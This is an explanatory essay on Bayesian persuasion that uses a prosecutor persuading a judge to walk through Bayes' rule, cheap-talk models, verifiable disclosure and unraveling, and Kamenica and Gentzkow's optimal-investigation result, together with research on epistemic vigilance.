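# Bayesian persuasion: how a sender who knows the receiver's beliefs can steer a fully rational receiver

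## Beliefs, evidence and decision thresholds

Bayesian persuasion is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A sender controls what evidence a receiver will see. The receiver uses the evidence to revise her beliefs and then acts, and the sender cares how she acts. He cannot pay her, threaten her or change what is at stake for her, so he can influence her only through what she learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the subject its name and its standard example, a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. They see the same structure in advertising, lobbying, financial disclosure and political campaigns.

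### The judge's problem

A judge has 100 defendants before her. She knows that 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, but not which are which. (Kamenica and Gentzkow use a single defendant who is guilty with 30 percent probability. The arithmetic is the same, but 100 defendants are easier to picture.) The unknown fact that matters to her decision, here guilt or innocence, is called the state. She scores 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one.

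If she puts the probability of guilt at p, convicting earns her p on average and acquitting earns her 1 − p. Convicting is better when p is above one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and by convention she convicts, as the prosecutor wants. One half is therefore her decision threshold, the lowest probability at which she takes the action the sender wants. Without any evidence, she puts every defendant's probability of guilt at 0.30, acquits all 100 and is right 70 times.

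The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction and 0 for every acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the judge hears no evidence, the judge acquits and the prosecutor scores 0.

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the general rule. If convicting an innocent person is r times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a judge who wants to minimize expected harm convicts when p/(1 − p) is greater than r, where p is her probability that the defendant is guilty. Her threshold is therefore r/(1 + r), which is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.9 when r is nine. Real criminal courts require much more than 0.5. Scholars who put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt" tend to choose about 0.95, while 0.5 fits the "preponderance of the evidence" standard used in civil suits.

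Many legal theorists doubt that any numerical probability of guilt is enough to justify a conviction. In one well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard. A prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict on that figure alone. This doubt is serious for trials but matters less here, because the judge stands in for anyone who switches between two options at some level of confidence, such as a shopper deciding whether to buy or a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

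### Bayes' rule by counting

Suppose the judge now has a forensic test that is right 80 percent of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Of the 30 guilty defendants, 24 test positive and 6 negative. Of the 70 innocent, 14 test positive and 56 negative. There are 38 positive results in total, so a defendant who tests positive is guilty with probability 24/38, or about 0.63. For a defendant who tests negative, the probability is 6/62, or about 0.10.

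The 0.30 she started from is her prior. The 0.63 and the 0.10 are her posteriors, the probabilities she holds once she has seen the result. Bayes' rule is the same count written in probabilities:

P(guilty | positive) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the share of all defendants who are guilty and test positive, and the bottom is the share who test positive, whether guilty or not.

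A positive result from a test that is right 80 percent of the time leaves the judge only 63 percent sure of guilt, because innocent defendants outnumber guilty ones and produce a fair number of false positives. The gap between the test's accuracy and the judge's confidence widens as the prior falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a blood match that 5 percent of unconnected people would show by coincidence. If the prior was 1 percent, a matching defendant is about 17 percent likely to be the source of the blood, not 95 percent.

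Most people get such problems wrong. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite meta-analyses in which about 4 percent of answers were correct when problems were stated as probabilities and about 24 percent when they were stated as counts of cases. The judge in the example makes no such mistakes. Economists assume this deliberately, so that anything the prosecutor gains from her cannot be the result of her errors in calculation.

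### Why the average belief stays put

Before the test, the judge can ask what she will believe on average after it. The answer is always her prior, and the proof takes two steps:

P(positive) × P(guilty | positive) + P(negative) × P(guilty | negative)
= P(guilty and positive) + P(guilty and negative)
= P(guilty)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second uses the fact that every guilty defendant gets one result or the other. In the example, 38 percent of defendants end with a 24/38 probability of guilt and 62 percent with a 6/62 probability, so the average is 24/100 + 6/100 = 30/100. The same argument works for a test with any finite number of possible results. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors Bayes plausible if its weighted average equals the prior.

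The requirement rules out counting every possible observation as evidence for the same conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, who in 1631 described how courts tried accused witches. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Such a court expects its confidence to rise whatever it finds, and by the proof above no consistent set of probabilities allows that. If a good life counts toward guilt, an evil life has to count against it. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan can let anyone legitimately expect their confidence to rise on average.

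The prosecutor can still benefit, because he cares about verdicts rather than the judge's average belief. A verdict depends only on which side of one half the judge's belief falls. The table compares four kinds of evidence the judge might have about the same 100 defendants.

| Evidence | Judge's beliefs afterwards | Average belief | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all 100 at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 70 |
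| Test right 60% of the time | 46 at 0.39, 54 at 0.22 | 0.30 | 0 | 70 |
| Test right 80% of the time | 38 at 0.63, 62 at 0.10 | 0.30 | 38 | 80 |
| Perfect test | 30 at 1, 70 at 0 | 0.30 | 30 | 100 |

The judge's average belief is the same in every row, but the spread around it differs, and the verdicts depend on the spread. The 60 percent test changes the judge's opinion of every defendant but changes no verdicts. The 80 percent test produces 38 convictions, eight more than there are guilty people, because 24 guilty and 14 innocent defendants test positive, and a positive result puts them all over the threshold. Negative results don't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would already acquit a defendant at 0.30 and still acquits at 0.10. Of the four rows, the prosecutor prefers the third. The 2011 theorem addresses how much better he could do with a test of his own design.

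The averaging rule holds only for someone who shares the judge's prior. A prosecutor who privately thinks half the defendants are guilty expects more positive results than the judge does, so he expects her average belief to rise to about 0.31 with the 60 percent test, 0.36 with the 80 percent test and 0.50 with the perfect one. *Information Validates the Prior* proves a general version of this result. Under certain ordering conditions, a person expects more informative evidence to bring someone else's average belief closer to the first person's prior. The standard example avoids this effect by giving the prosecutor and judge the same prior of 0.30, so neither expects the evidence to raise or lower her belief on average.

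### Information policies and commitment

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor runs the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. Each such plan is an information policy, a rule fixed in advance that gives the chance of each message in each state. Under the 80 percent test, for example, the message is "positive" with chance 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent, and "negative" otherwise. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole rule a "signal", though in ordinary English that word suggests a single message.) The judge sees which policy the prosecutor chose, then sees the message, and updates on both.

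The law in the story requires the prosecutor to report whatever the investigation turns up. This is commitment, which means the sender must follow the policy he announced even when he dislikes the result. Clinical trials come close to this because major medical journals will consider a randomized trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient.

A sender such as the prosecutor benefits from being bound to report the laboratory's findings truthfully, because his reports can influence the judge only if he cannot fake them. If he were free to say "positive" whatever the laboratory found, he would say it every time. The judge would know this and learn nothing from the report, so her belief that the defendant is guilty would stay at 0.30 and she would acquit everyone.

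### Epistemic vigilance

Outside the model, people rarely compute posteriors or have a law that forces speakers to be honest, but they do have rougher defenses. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have cognitive mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed by others, which it calls epistemic vigilance. People use these mechanisms to assess a source's competence and honesty, and a message's plausibility, before they accept the message.

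Their case for such mechanisms starts from a conflict of interest. A listener wants true, relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best with whichever message works, true or false. If listeners believed everything, deception could cancel out what they gain from listening. Yet people communicate all the time, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. Because this inference rests on the survival of communication, it doesn't show how well listeners calibrate their trust in any particular case. Sperber (2013) later defended the view against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, maintaining that hearers' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty.

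Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to barge into them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

Some of the checks concern the source. A good informant is competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan, for example, may be reliable on Japanese prints in general but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. In one experiment, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Such quick impressions are not necessarily accurate. Research on lie detection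 has found that even trained people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner.

Other checks concern the content of a remark. Understanding it already brings some related beliefs to mind, and a clash with those beliefs prompts a closer look. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you can't accept both, because medical training takes years. Whether you doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor depends on how much you trust her and how sure you were about Gil.

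Psychologists disagree about how early these checks begin. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of supposed Hopi words, marked each statement true or false, and distracted some participants while the mark was showing. As Gilbert had predicted, distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people accept a statement before they check it. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what the Hopi words meant. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

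There is better evidence on how people treat a speaker's motives. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which 626 American adults read about someone recommending a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card case, the adviser was a stranger, neighbor, close friend or romantic partner who stood to earn a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. People believed the advice less as the bonus grew, but the effect was smaller when the adviser seemed to care about them. Average answers correlated with a Bayesian model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, but a crude rule that subtracts incentive from benevolence explained just as much of the variation. A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the two by using situations in which adviser and listener both benefited. Larger rewards then made the advice more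 credible, as the Bayesian model predicts and the subtraction rule does not. Both experiments used imagined situations with the incentives spelled out, and the researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that adviser and listener gained together, so the results show how people can take a motive into account once they are aware of it.

The prosecutor fails the check on benevolence because the judge knows his motive. But he cannot lie, and a true laboratory report need not conflict with anything she believes, so her remaining defense is to ask why she is seeing this evidence and not some other. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models listeners who do ask. In its example, an investigator with pharmaceutical funding truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Simulated listeners who assumed that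 the speaker meant to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, took longer but recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

That defense works by filling in what a speaker has left out, but the prosecutor reports every result, and the judge knows which test he ordered and why. The table above took the tests as given. Now the prosecutor chooses them, and he wants convictions. Can he still steer the judge, that is, make her more likely to convict than if he had sent her nothing, when she reasons perfectly and knows what he wants?

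## 1981–1986: how suspicion limits a biased speaker

Economists were asking how far a biased sender can influence a rational receiver thirty years before Kamenica and Gentzkow published their theorem. In the older models, the sender knows the state when he speaks and hasn't committed to what he will say, so he sends whatever message suits him best. The receiver knows this and discounts what she hears. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of these theories assume either that information is verifiable, so the sender can withhold it but cannot lie, or that he can say anything. The prosecutor gets no convictions if he can say anything, whereas with verifiable evidence he convicts all of the guilty and none of the innocent.

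### An adviser with a known bias

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, can't be checked and doesn't commit anyone to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a biased expert can convey through cheap talk.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates their model with an adviser who briefs a president on a military conflict. The state, t, is the amount the president would spend if she knew everything the adviser knows, on a scale from 0 to 1. She starts out thinking every value equally likely. If she spends y, her loss is (y − t)², so she wants to spend t. The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)², so he always wants her to spend b more than that. Both want her to spend more on a worse conflict. She knows the size of his bias, b, but not t.

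After any message, her best decision is the average of the states she still thinks possible. If she learns only that t lies in some interval, she picks the midpoint.

Economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. One equilibrium, called babbling, always exists. The president ignores the adviser and spends 0.5, and the adviser, knowing this, says the same thing whatever he has seen.

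Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the president believed every number the adviser gave her, he would report t + b instead of t and get exactly the spending he wanted. She would then stop taking his numbers at face value.

A vaguer report can survive. Suppose he says "low" when t is below some cut-off c and "high" when it is above. She responds to "low" with c/2 and to "high" with (1 + c)/2. When t is exactly c, he must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise he would misreport states close to the cut-off. His ideal spending at that point is c + b, so it has to lie halfway between her two responses:

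c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

The "low" interval has length ½ − 2b and the "high" interval ½ + 2b, so "high" is 4b longer. This extra length keeps the adviser honest when the state is just below the cut-off. He would like somewhat more spending than "low" gets him, but "high" covers so many states that it would get him too much.

The cut-off has to be above 0, so b must be less than 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the adviser conveys nothing.

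### Why he can only name an interval

A code with more messages than "low" and "high" can convey more, but each message must still stand for an interval of states. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), proves this for these preferences. Of any two decisions the adviser can bring about by choosing his words, he prefers the one closer to his ideal, t + b. Since his ideal rises with t, he switches from preferring the lower decision to preferring the higher one at a single state. The states that lead to any given decision therefore form an interval.

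Any two decisions must also be at least 2b apart. At the switching state t, both are equally far from his ideal. The lower one is an average of states at or below t, so it is at least b below his ideal, and the higher one must therefore be at least b above it. This means only a limited number of decisions fit between 0 and 1.

The rule about lengths follows from the same indifference. Let t be the boundary between an interval of length L and the next one up, of length L′. The president's responses are t − L/2 and t + L′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (L′ − L)/4. This has to equal the adviser's ideal, t + b, so L′ = L + 4b, which means each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

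Now let b be 1/20, so 4b is 0.2. With three messages, the lengths are L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so L is about 0.133.

| Message | States it covers | Length | President spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A fourth message would not fit, since the extra lengths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) add up to more than 1. In general, k messages require b to be less than 1/(2k(k − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Crawford and Sobel proved that talk takes this interval form for a much broader class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

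The president's suspicion leaves the adviser worse off too. Her average squared error is 0.083 under babbling and 0.016 with three messages. His average loss is always hers plus b², here 0.0025, because her decisions are right on average whatever he does, so he can never raise them overall. He loses about 0.018 with three messages, but would lose only 0.0025 if he were unable to lie.

At b = 1/20 there are also equilibria with one message and with two. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that the most informative equilibrium is the natural one to expect. Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that supports this view. Since the adviser's bias is upward, the president should presumably believe him if he admits that the state is 0, so an equilibrium looks doubtful if he would gain by admitting it. With two messages, an adviser who sees state 0 gets spending of 0.2 when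 he wants 0.05, so he would rather admit the state and get 0. With three messages he gets 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so he doesn't gain by admitting the state.

Honesty is limited partly because the adviser can exaggerate slightly. In a variant by Wolitzky, the only possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The smallest lie then moves the president's decision by 1/4, which is far too much for an adviser who wants only 1/20 more. The adviser tells the whole truth at any bias up to 1/8. At a bias of 3/16 he no longer does, because when the state is 0, reporting 1/4 puts the decision 1/16 from his ideal, while the truth would leave it 3/16 away.

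### The prosecutor's word

Suppose the prosecutor knows which 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and can tell the judge, but can't prove it. Unlike the adviser, he shares no interests with his listener, because he wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

The prosecutor would make the same claim about all 100 defendants, so the judge would learn no more from it than from a laboratory report that the prosecutor was free to fake, which is nothing. With only the prosecutor's word to go on, the judge acquits everyone, including the guilty, even though the prosecutor could name them and the judge would like to know who they are.

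At a prior of 0.30, the prosecutor still can't win a conviction even if the judge tosses a coin when she is exactly undecided. He uses only messages that give the best available chance of conviction, so they must all give the same chance. If that chance were above zero, every message he uses would have to leave her belief in guilt at 0.5 or higher. Her average belief would then be at least 0.5, but it must equal her prior of 0.30.

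Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves a general version for two possible states and a receiver whose possible actions form a single scale from worse to better for the sender. If the sender cares only about getting a higher action, no equilibrium contains a message that gets him a better action than silence would. Little finds this puzzling because much of politics consists of people talking to get others to do things. He treats the main theories of persuasion as different ways of relaxing the assumptions behind the result.

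### When a known motive leaves room for talk

When the receiver has more options, a sender whose aim is fixed and known can sometimes gain from talk. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good and the other is bad, and the lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. She will adopt a reform only if she is at least 75 percent sure it is good, and otherwise she keeps the status quo. The think tank values the status quo at 0, reform 1 at 1 and reform 2 at 2, whichever reform is good. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0.

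Simple honesty fails here too, because if the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But suppose the think tank makes that recommendation less reliable. Out of 60 such decisions, each reform is the good one in 30. The think tank recommends reform 2 in all 30 cases where reform 2 is good and in 10 of the cases where reform 1 is good. It recommends reform 1 in the other 20.

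A recommendation of reform 1 is now always right, so the lawmaker adopts it and the think tank gets 1. A recommendation of reform 2 is right in 30 cases out of 40, which is exactly her threshold for adopting it. She adopts it half the time, which also gives the think tank 1 on average. Since the think tank gets the same average payoff from either message, it has no reason to depart from the plan. The plan has raised its payoff from 0 to 1. According to Lipnowski and Ravid, the sender gains credibility by degrading the information that serves him best.

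They prove a general test for when this works. For any information policy, whether or not the sender would want to stick to it, the test compares his payoff from its worst message with his payoff from saying nothing. If the worst message gives him more, he can obtain its payoff through cheap talk. If no policy meets this condition, cheap talk gains him nothing. The think tank passes because even its worst message under full honesty gives it a payoff of 1. The prosecutor fails because the judge's beliefs must average 0.30, so every policy has at least one message that leaves her at 0.30 or below, where she acquits.

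The think tank would do better still if it could commit to its plan. It could then count on the lawmaker to adopt reform 2 whenever she was exactly at her threshold, and its average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3. Lipnowski and Ravid show that with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, the sender either already gets his best possible outcome through talk or would gain from commitment.

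A seller can also be believed when he doesn't mind which of his products a customer buys. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh with two products. The customer's value for each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller truthfully names the better product, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. He has no reason to lie about which is better, and both sides gain. Chung and Harbaugh tested a recommendation game of this type and found that behavior largely matched the theory. Customers partly discounted a recommendation for a product when they knew the seller earned a higher commission on it.

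Wolitzky questions how robust these equilibria are. In the lawmaker example, the think tank has to recommend reform 2 more often when that reform is good than when it is bad, but it has no incentive to do so, because it always does equally well with either message. Even a slight private reason to prefer one message would presumably decide which one it sent, and the recommendation would no longer depend on which reform was good. The example of the seller who names the better product looks less contrived, since the think tank has to lie at a precise rate, but the seller is also indifferent about what he says.

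### Evidence that nobody can fake

In the other group of models, the sender can prove what he knows. He may stay silent or be vague, but he cannot lie. This line of work began with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom's main example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

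According to the unraveling argument, a seller with a poor product cannot gain by keeping quiet about it. Suppose ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10. Each can prove his product's quality at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If all ten stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 5.5. The sellers with qualities 6 to 10 would do better by proving their quality, and the same argument then applies to the sellers who are still silent.

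| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who gains by proving his quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 only | 1 | nobody |

In the end only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking, so buyers take silence to mean the worst quality. Buyers and sellers who can follow this reasoning go straight to the last row, without the sellers having to drop out in rounds.

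Milgrom's own proof is shorter and uses the rule that a receiver's average belief must equal her prior. In equilibrium no seller can be underrated, because he could always have proved his true quality. Buyers' ratings must also equal true quality on average, so if no seller is underrated, none can be overrated either. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Vagueness doesn't help the salesman. If he reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that the product barely meets it. Milgrom uses the term "extreme skepticism" for drawing the least favorable conclusion that a report allows.

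Babbling has no counterpart here, because proof is informative even if everyone expected the salesman's reports to be meaningless. Under that expectation, a buyer would do well to ignore an unsupported claim. Milgrom notes that she could in principle resolve to ignore proof too, in which case the salesman might as well report nothing. Milgrom rules this out because ignoring proof that a product is excellent would hurt her once she had seen it.

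Full disclosure also depends on what the sender can prove. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, considers a sender who wants the receiver to think the state is high. If he can prove that the state is at least as high as it really is, the receiver learns the state. If he can prove only that it is no higher than it really is, full disclosure does not follow, because a sender seldom wants to distinguish himself from senders with better news.

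In another version of the example, the prosecutor has a file on each defendant that proves guilt or innocence. He can show the judge the file or withhold it, but he cannot alter it. He shows the 30 files that prove guilt, and the judge convicts those defendants. He withholds the other 70, and she acquits because she infers that he would have shown them if they had helped him. All 100 verdicts are correct, as they would be with a perfect test.

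Without his evidence she would have convicted nobody, so he has steered her, but only toward the verdicts she would have chosen had she known everything. He also cannot get anyone else convicted by keeping files closed. If she convicted defendants with closed files, he would close all 100. A closed file would then leave her belief that the defendant is guilty at 0.30, and she would acquit.

### What stops the unraveling

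The argument needs several conditions to hold, and Milgrom states two of them explicitly. Communication must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. The second condition is demanding because it amounts to assuming, as he puts it, that the buyer can verify statements like "I have reported everything I know."

The process stops partway if proving quality costs money. If each of the ten sellers must pay 2 to have his quality certified, the sellers with qualities 1 to 4 can all stay silent. Buyers pay each of them the average, 2.5, whereas the best of the four would keep only 2 after paying for certification. Buyers then know only that a silent seller's quality is 4 or less.

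Limits on the buyer's attention have a similar effect. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data. He shows her the most favorable ones, and she assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst item he showed. She knows how he chose, so she isn't fooled, but she ends up less informed.

A naive receiver infers nothing from silence. She updates on what she is shown but not on why she was shown it, which makes her easier to mislead. When the evidence is one conclusive file per defendant, a judge's naivety does no harm, because a closed file leaves her belief in guilt at 0.30 and she acquits anyway. It becomes a problem when the prosecutor can choose which of several imperfect results to show her.

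Suppose he runs the 80 percent test twice on each defendant, with independent errors, and shows the judge only positive results. On average, 22 defendants test positive both times, and 19.2 of them are guilty. Another 32 test positive once and negative once. Of those, 9.6 are guilty, which is 30 percent, the same share as before testing, because the two results cancel out. A naive judge who sees one positive result raises her belief in guilt to 0.63, as she would after a single test, and convicts, so she convicts 54 defendants in total. A skeptical judge who knows there were two tests infers that the missing result was negative. Her belief returns to 0.30 and she acquits, so she convicts only the 22 defendants with two positive results.

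In later laboratory studies, many participants were not skeptical enough of silence and assumed that withheld information was more favorable than it was. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties with opposed interests can help protect a less sophisticated decision-maker by bringing out information she would not have known to ask for. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study firms and campaigns that use personal data to choose which true information each person sees. Some of their findings depend on whether people are wary of the data collection.

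Even a perfectly skeptical judge can draw her inference from a lone positive result only if she knows that a second test took place. In 1981, Milgrom suggested modeling a salesman when the buyer cannot verify how much data he has, but did not explore the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analyzed a closely related case, in which investors do not know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news, so the unraveling stops.

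The same thing can happen in court. Suppose the prosecutor runs a second test on only 40 of the 100 defendants, chosen without regard to guilt, and the judge knows this number but not which 40. When he shows her a single positive, it may be the only result, or he may be hiding a negative. On average, 22.8 defendants have a positive as their only result, and 12.8 have a positive and a hidden negative. Just over half of these defendants are guilty, so her belief in guilt is 0.51 and she convicts them all.

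| Judge | Defendants tested twice | Belief after a lone positive | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | all 100 | 0.63 | 54 |
| Skeptical | all 100, as she knows | 0.30 | 22 |
| Skeptical | 40, but she cannot tell which | 0.51 | 44 |

If the prosecutor had to show every result in the last case, he would win 31.6 convictions on average. Hiding negative results wins him another 12.8, one for each result hidden, even though the judge makes no mistakes and knows his strategy. She cannot correct for the missing results one defendant at a time because she cannot tell which defendants have hidden results.

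This advantage exists because she doesn't know what he holds. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge does know, because she sees which test the prosecutor ordered and the law makes him report the result. This obligation commits him in a way that lets him do better than either older model would allow with the same knowledge of guilt, even though it looks like another protection for the judge.

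## 2011: persuading a rational judge with honest evidence

If the prosecutor can choose the investigation, he can get 60 of the 100 defendants convicted, twice as many as are guilty, even though the judge makes no mistakes and knows what the prosecutor wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow circulated their theory as a working paper in November 2009 and published it in 2011. It includes a general method for finding the sender's best information policy.

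### Sixty convictions

The best investigation has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest.

Such an investigation can be quite ordinary. Suppose every culprit left blood at the scene, and 3 in 7 people share the culprit's blood group. A blood-group test then matches all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones. The prosecutor orders this test but not a DNA test, which would clear every innocent defendant.

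| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | convict |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | acquit |

The judge's average belief that a defendant is guilty is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, which has to equal her prior. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 are innocent, that the test matches 3/7 of those 70, and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions.

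Knowing the prosecutor's motive doesn't help the judge decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. He knew no more than she did about who was guilty when he chose the test, so she can't infer anything about guilt from his choice. She knows he chose this test because a DNA test would have given him only 30 convictions, and he hasn't hidden a second result. She has only the test result to use, and a defendant with a "guilty" result is as likely to be guilty as not.

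By convention, the judge convicts when her belief in guilt is exactly 0.5, but the prosecutor would do almost as well if she acquitted. The prosecutor could use a slightly more accurate test that matched 29 of the innocent instead of 30. Her belief after a match would then be 30/59, or about 0.51, and she would convict 59 defendants instead of 60.

### Why no investigation does better

The earlier test, which is right 80 percent of the time, produces 38 convictions, but the prosecutor can get more. It misses six guilty defendants. If it caught them, he would have 44 convictions, and the judge's belief in guilt after a positive result would be 30/44, or 0.68. She needs only 0.5 to convict, so he can let the test match more innocent people, up to 30 in total. If it matched one more, her belief would fall below 0.5 and she would acquit everybody who matched.

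This is the limit for every investigation, however many possible results it has. The judge convicts after a given result only if at least half of the defendants with that result are guilty. Therefore, at least half of the people she convicts overall are guilty. Only 30 defendants are guilty, so she can't convict more than 60.

By the same count, if the judge convicts only at a belief of q or higher, the prosecutor can get at most 30/q convictions. That is about 33 at a threshold of 0.9, and between 31 and 32 at 0.95, the figure scholars tend to give for "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nearly all of the prosecutor's advantage in the example comes from the judge's willingness to convict on even odds.

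With a threshold of 0.4, he could get 75 people convicted, 45 of them innocent. The judge's wishes would then be closer to his, but she would learn less because he would order a less accurate test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the best policy either more or less informative. In the cheap-talk model of the adviser and the president, by contrast, a smaller bias allowed more communication.

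### Any average-preserving set of beliefs is possible

The judge's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of beliefs that meets this condition Bayes-plausible, and they prove that this is the only restriction on what an information policy can produce.

In the example, the proof amounts to sorting defendants into piles. Suppose the prosecutor wants the judge to assign a 0.6 probability of guilt to 25 defendants and 0.2 to the other 75. He needs 15 guilty people in the pile of 25 and another 15 in the pile of 75. Together, the piles contain exactly the 30 guilty and 70 innocent defendants, as Bayes plausibility guarantees, so the sorting is possible. A test that sends half of the guilty and one seventh of the innocent to the smaller pile produces this split.

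The general formula for the policy is:

P(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) × τₛ / μ₀(ω)

Here s is a message and ω (omega) is a state. The prior probability of the state is μ₀(ω), the posterior the sender wants after the message is μₛ(ω), and τₛ is how often he wants the message to occur. The product on top is the share of all cases in which the state is ω and the message is s. Dividing by the prior turns it into a chance within that state. For the best investigation, he wants a belief of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest:

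P("guilty" | guilty) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1
P("guilty" | innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7

In each state, the message probabilities add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. Applying Bayes' rule to the resulting policy gives back the same posteriors.

So the sender can decide which beliefs he would like the receiver to hold, check that they average to her prior, and then work out an investigation that produces them. He doesn't have to search through every possible investigation.

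The sender also never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two different results would both lead the judge to convict, he can merge them into one. Convicting was her best choice after each, so it is still her best choice after the merged result. Every policy is therefore equivalent to one in which each message recommends an action the receiver is willing to take. Kamenica and Gentzkow show in their web appendix that the sender never needs more messages than there are states.

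### Drawing the concave closure

The remaining problem, which beliefs to aim for, can be solved with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff. The payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there.

Any test with two results gives two points on this step. The prosecutor's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior, 0.3, because averaging the two beliefs uses the same weights as averaging the two payoffs. A perfect test joins (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the height at 0.3 is 0.3. The 80 percent test joins a point at 0.10 on the lower part of the step to one at 0.63 on the upper part, so the height at 0.3 is 0.38.

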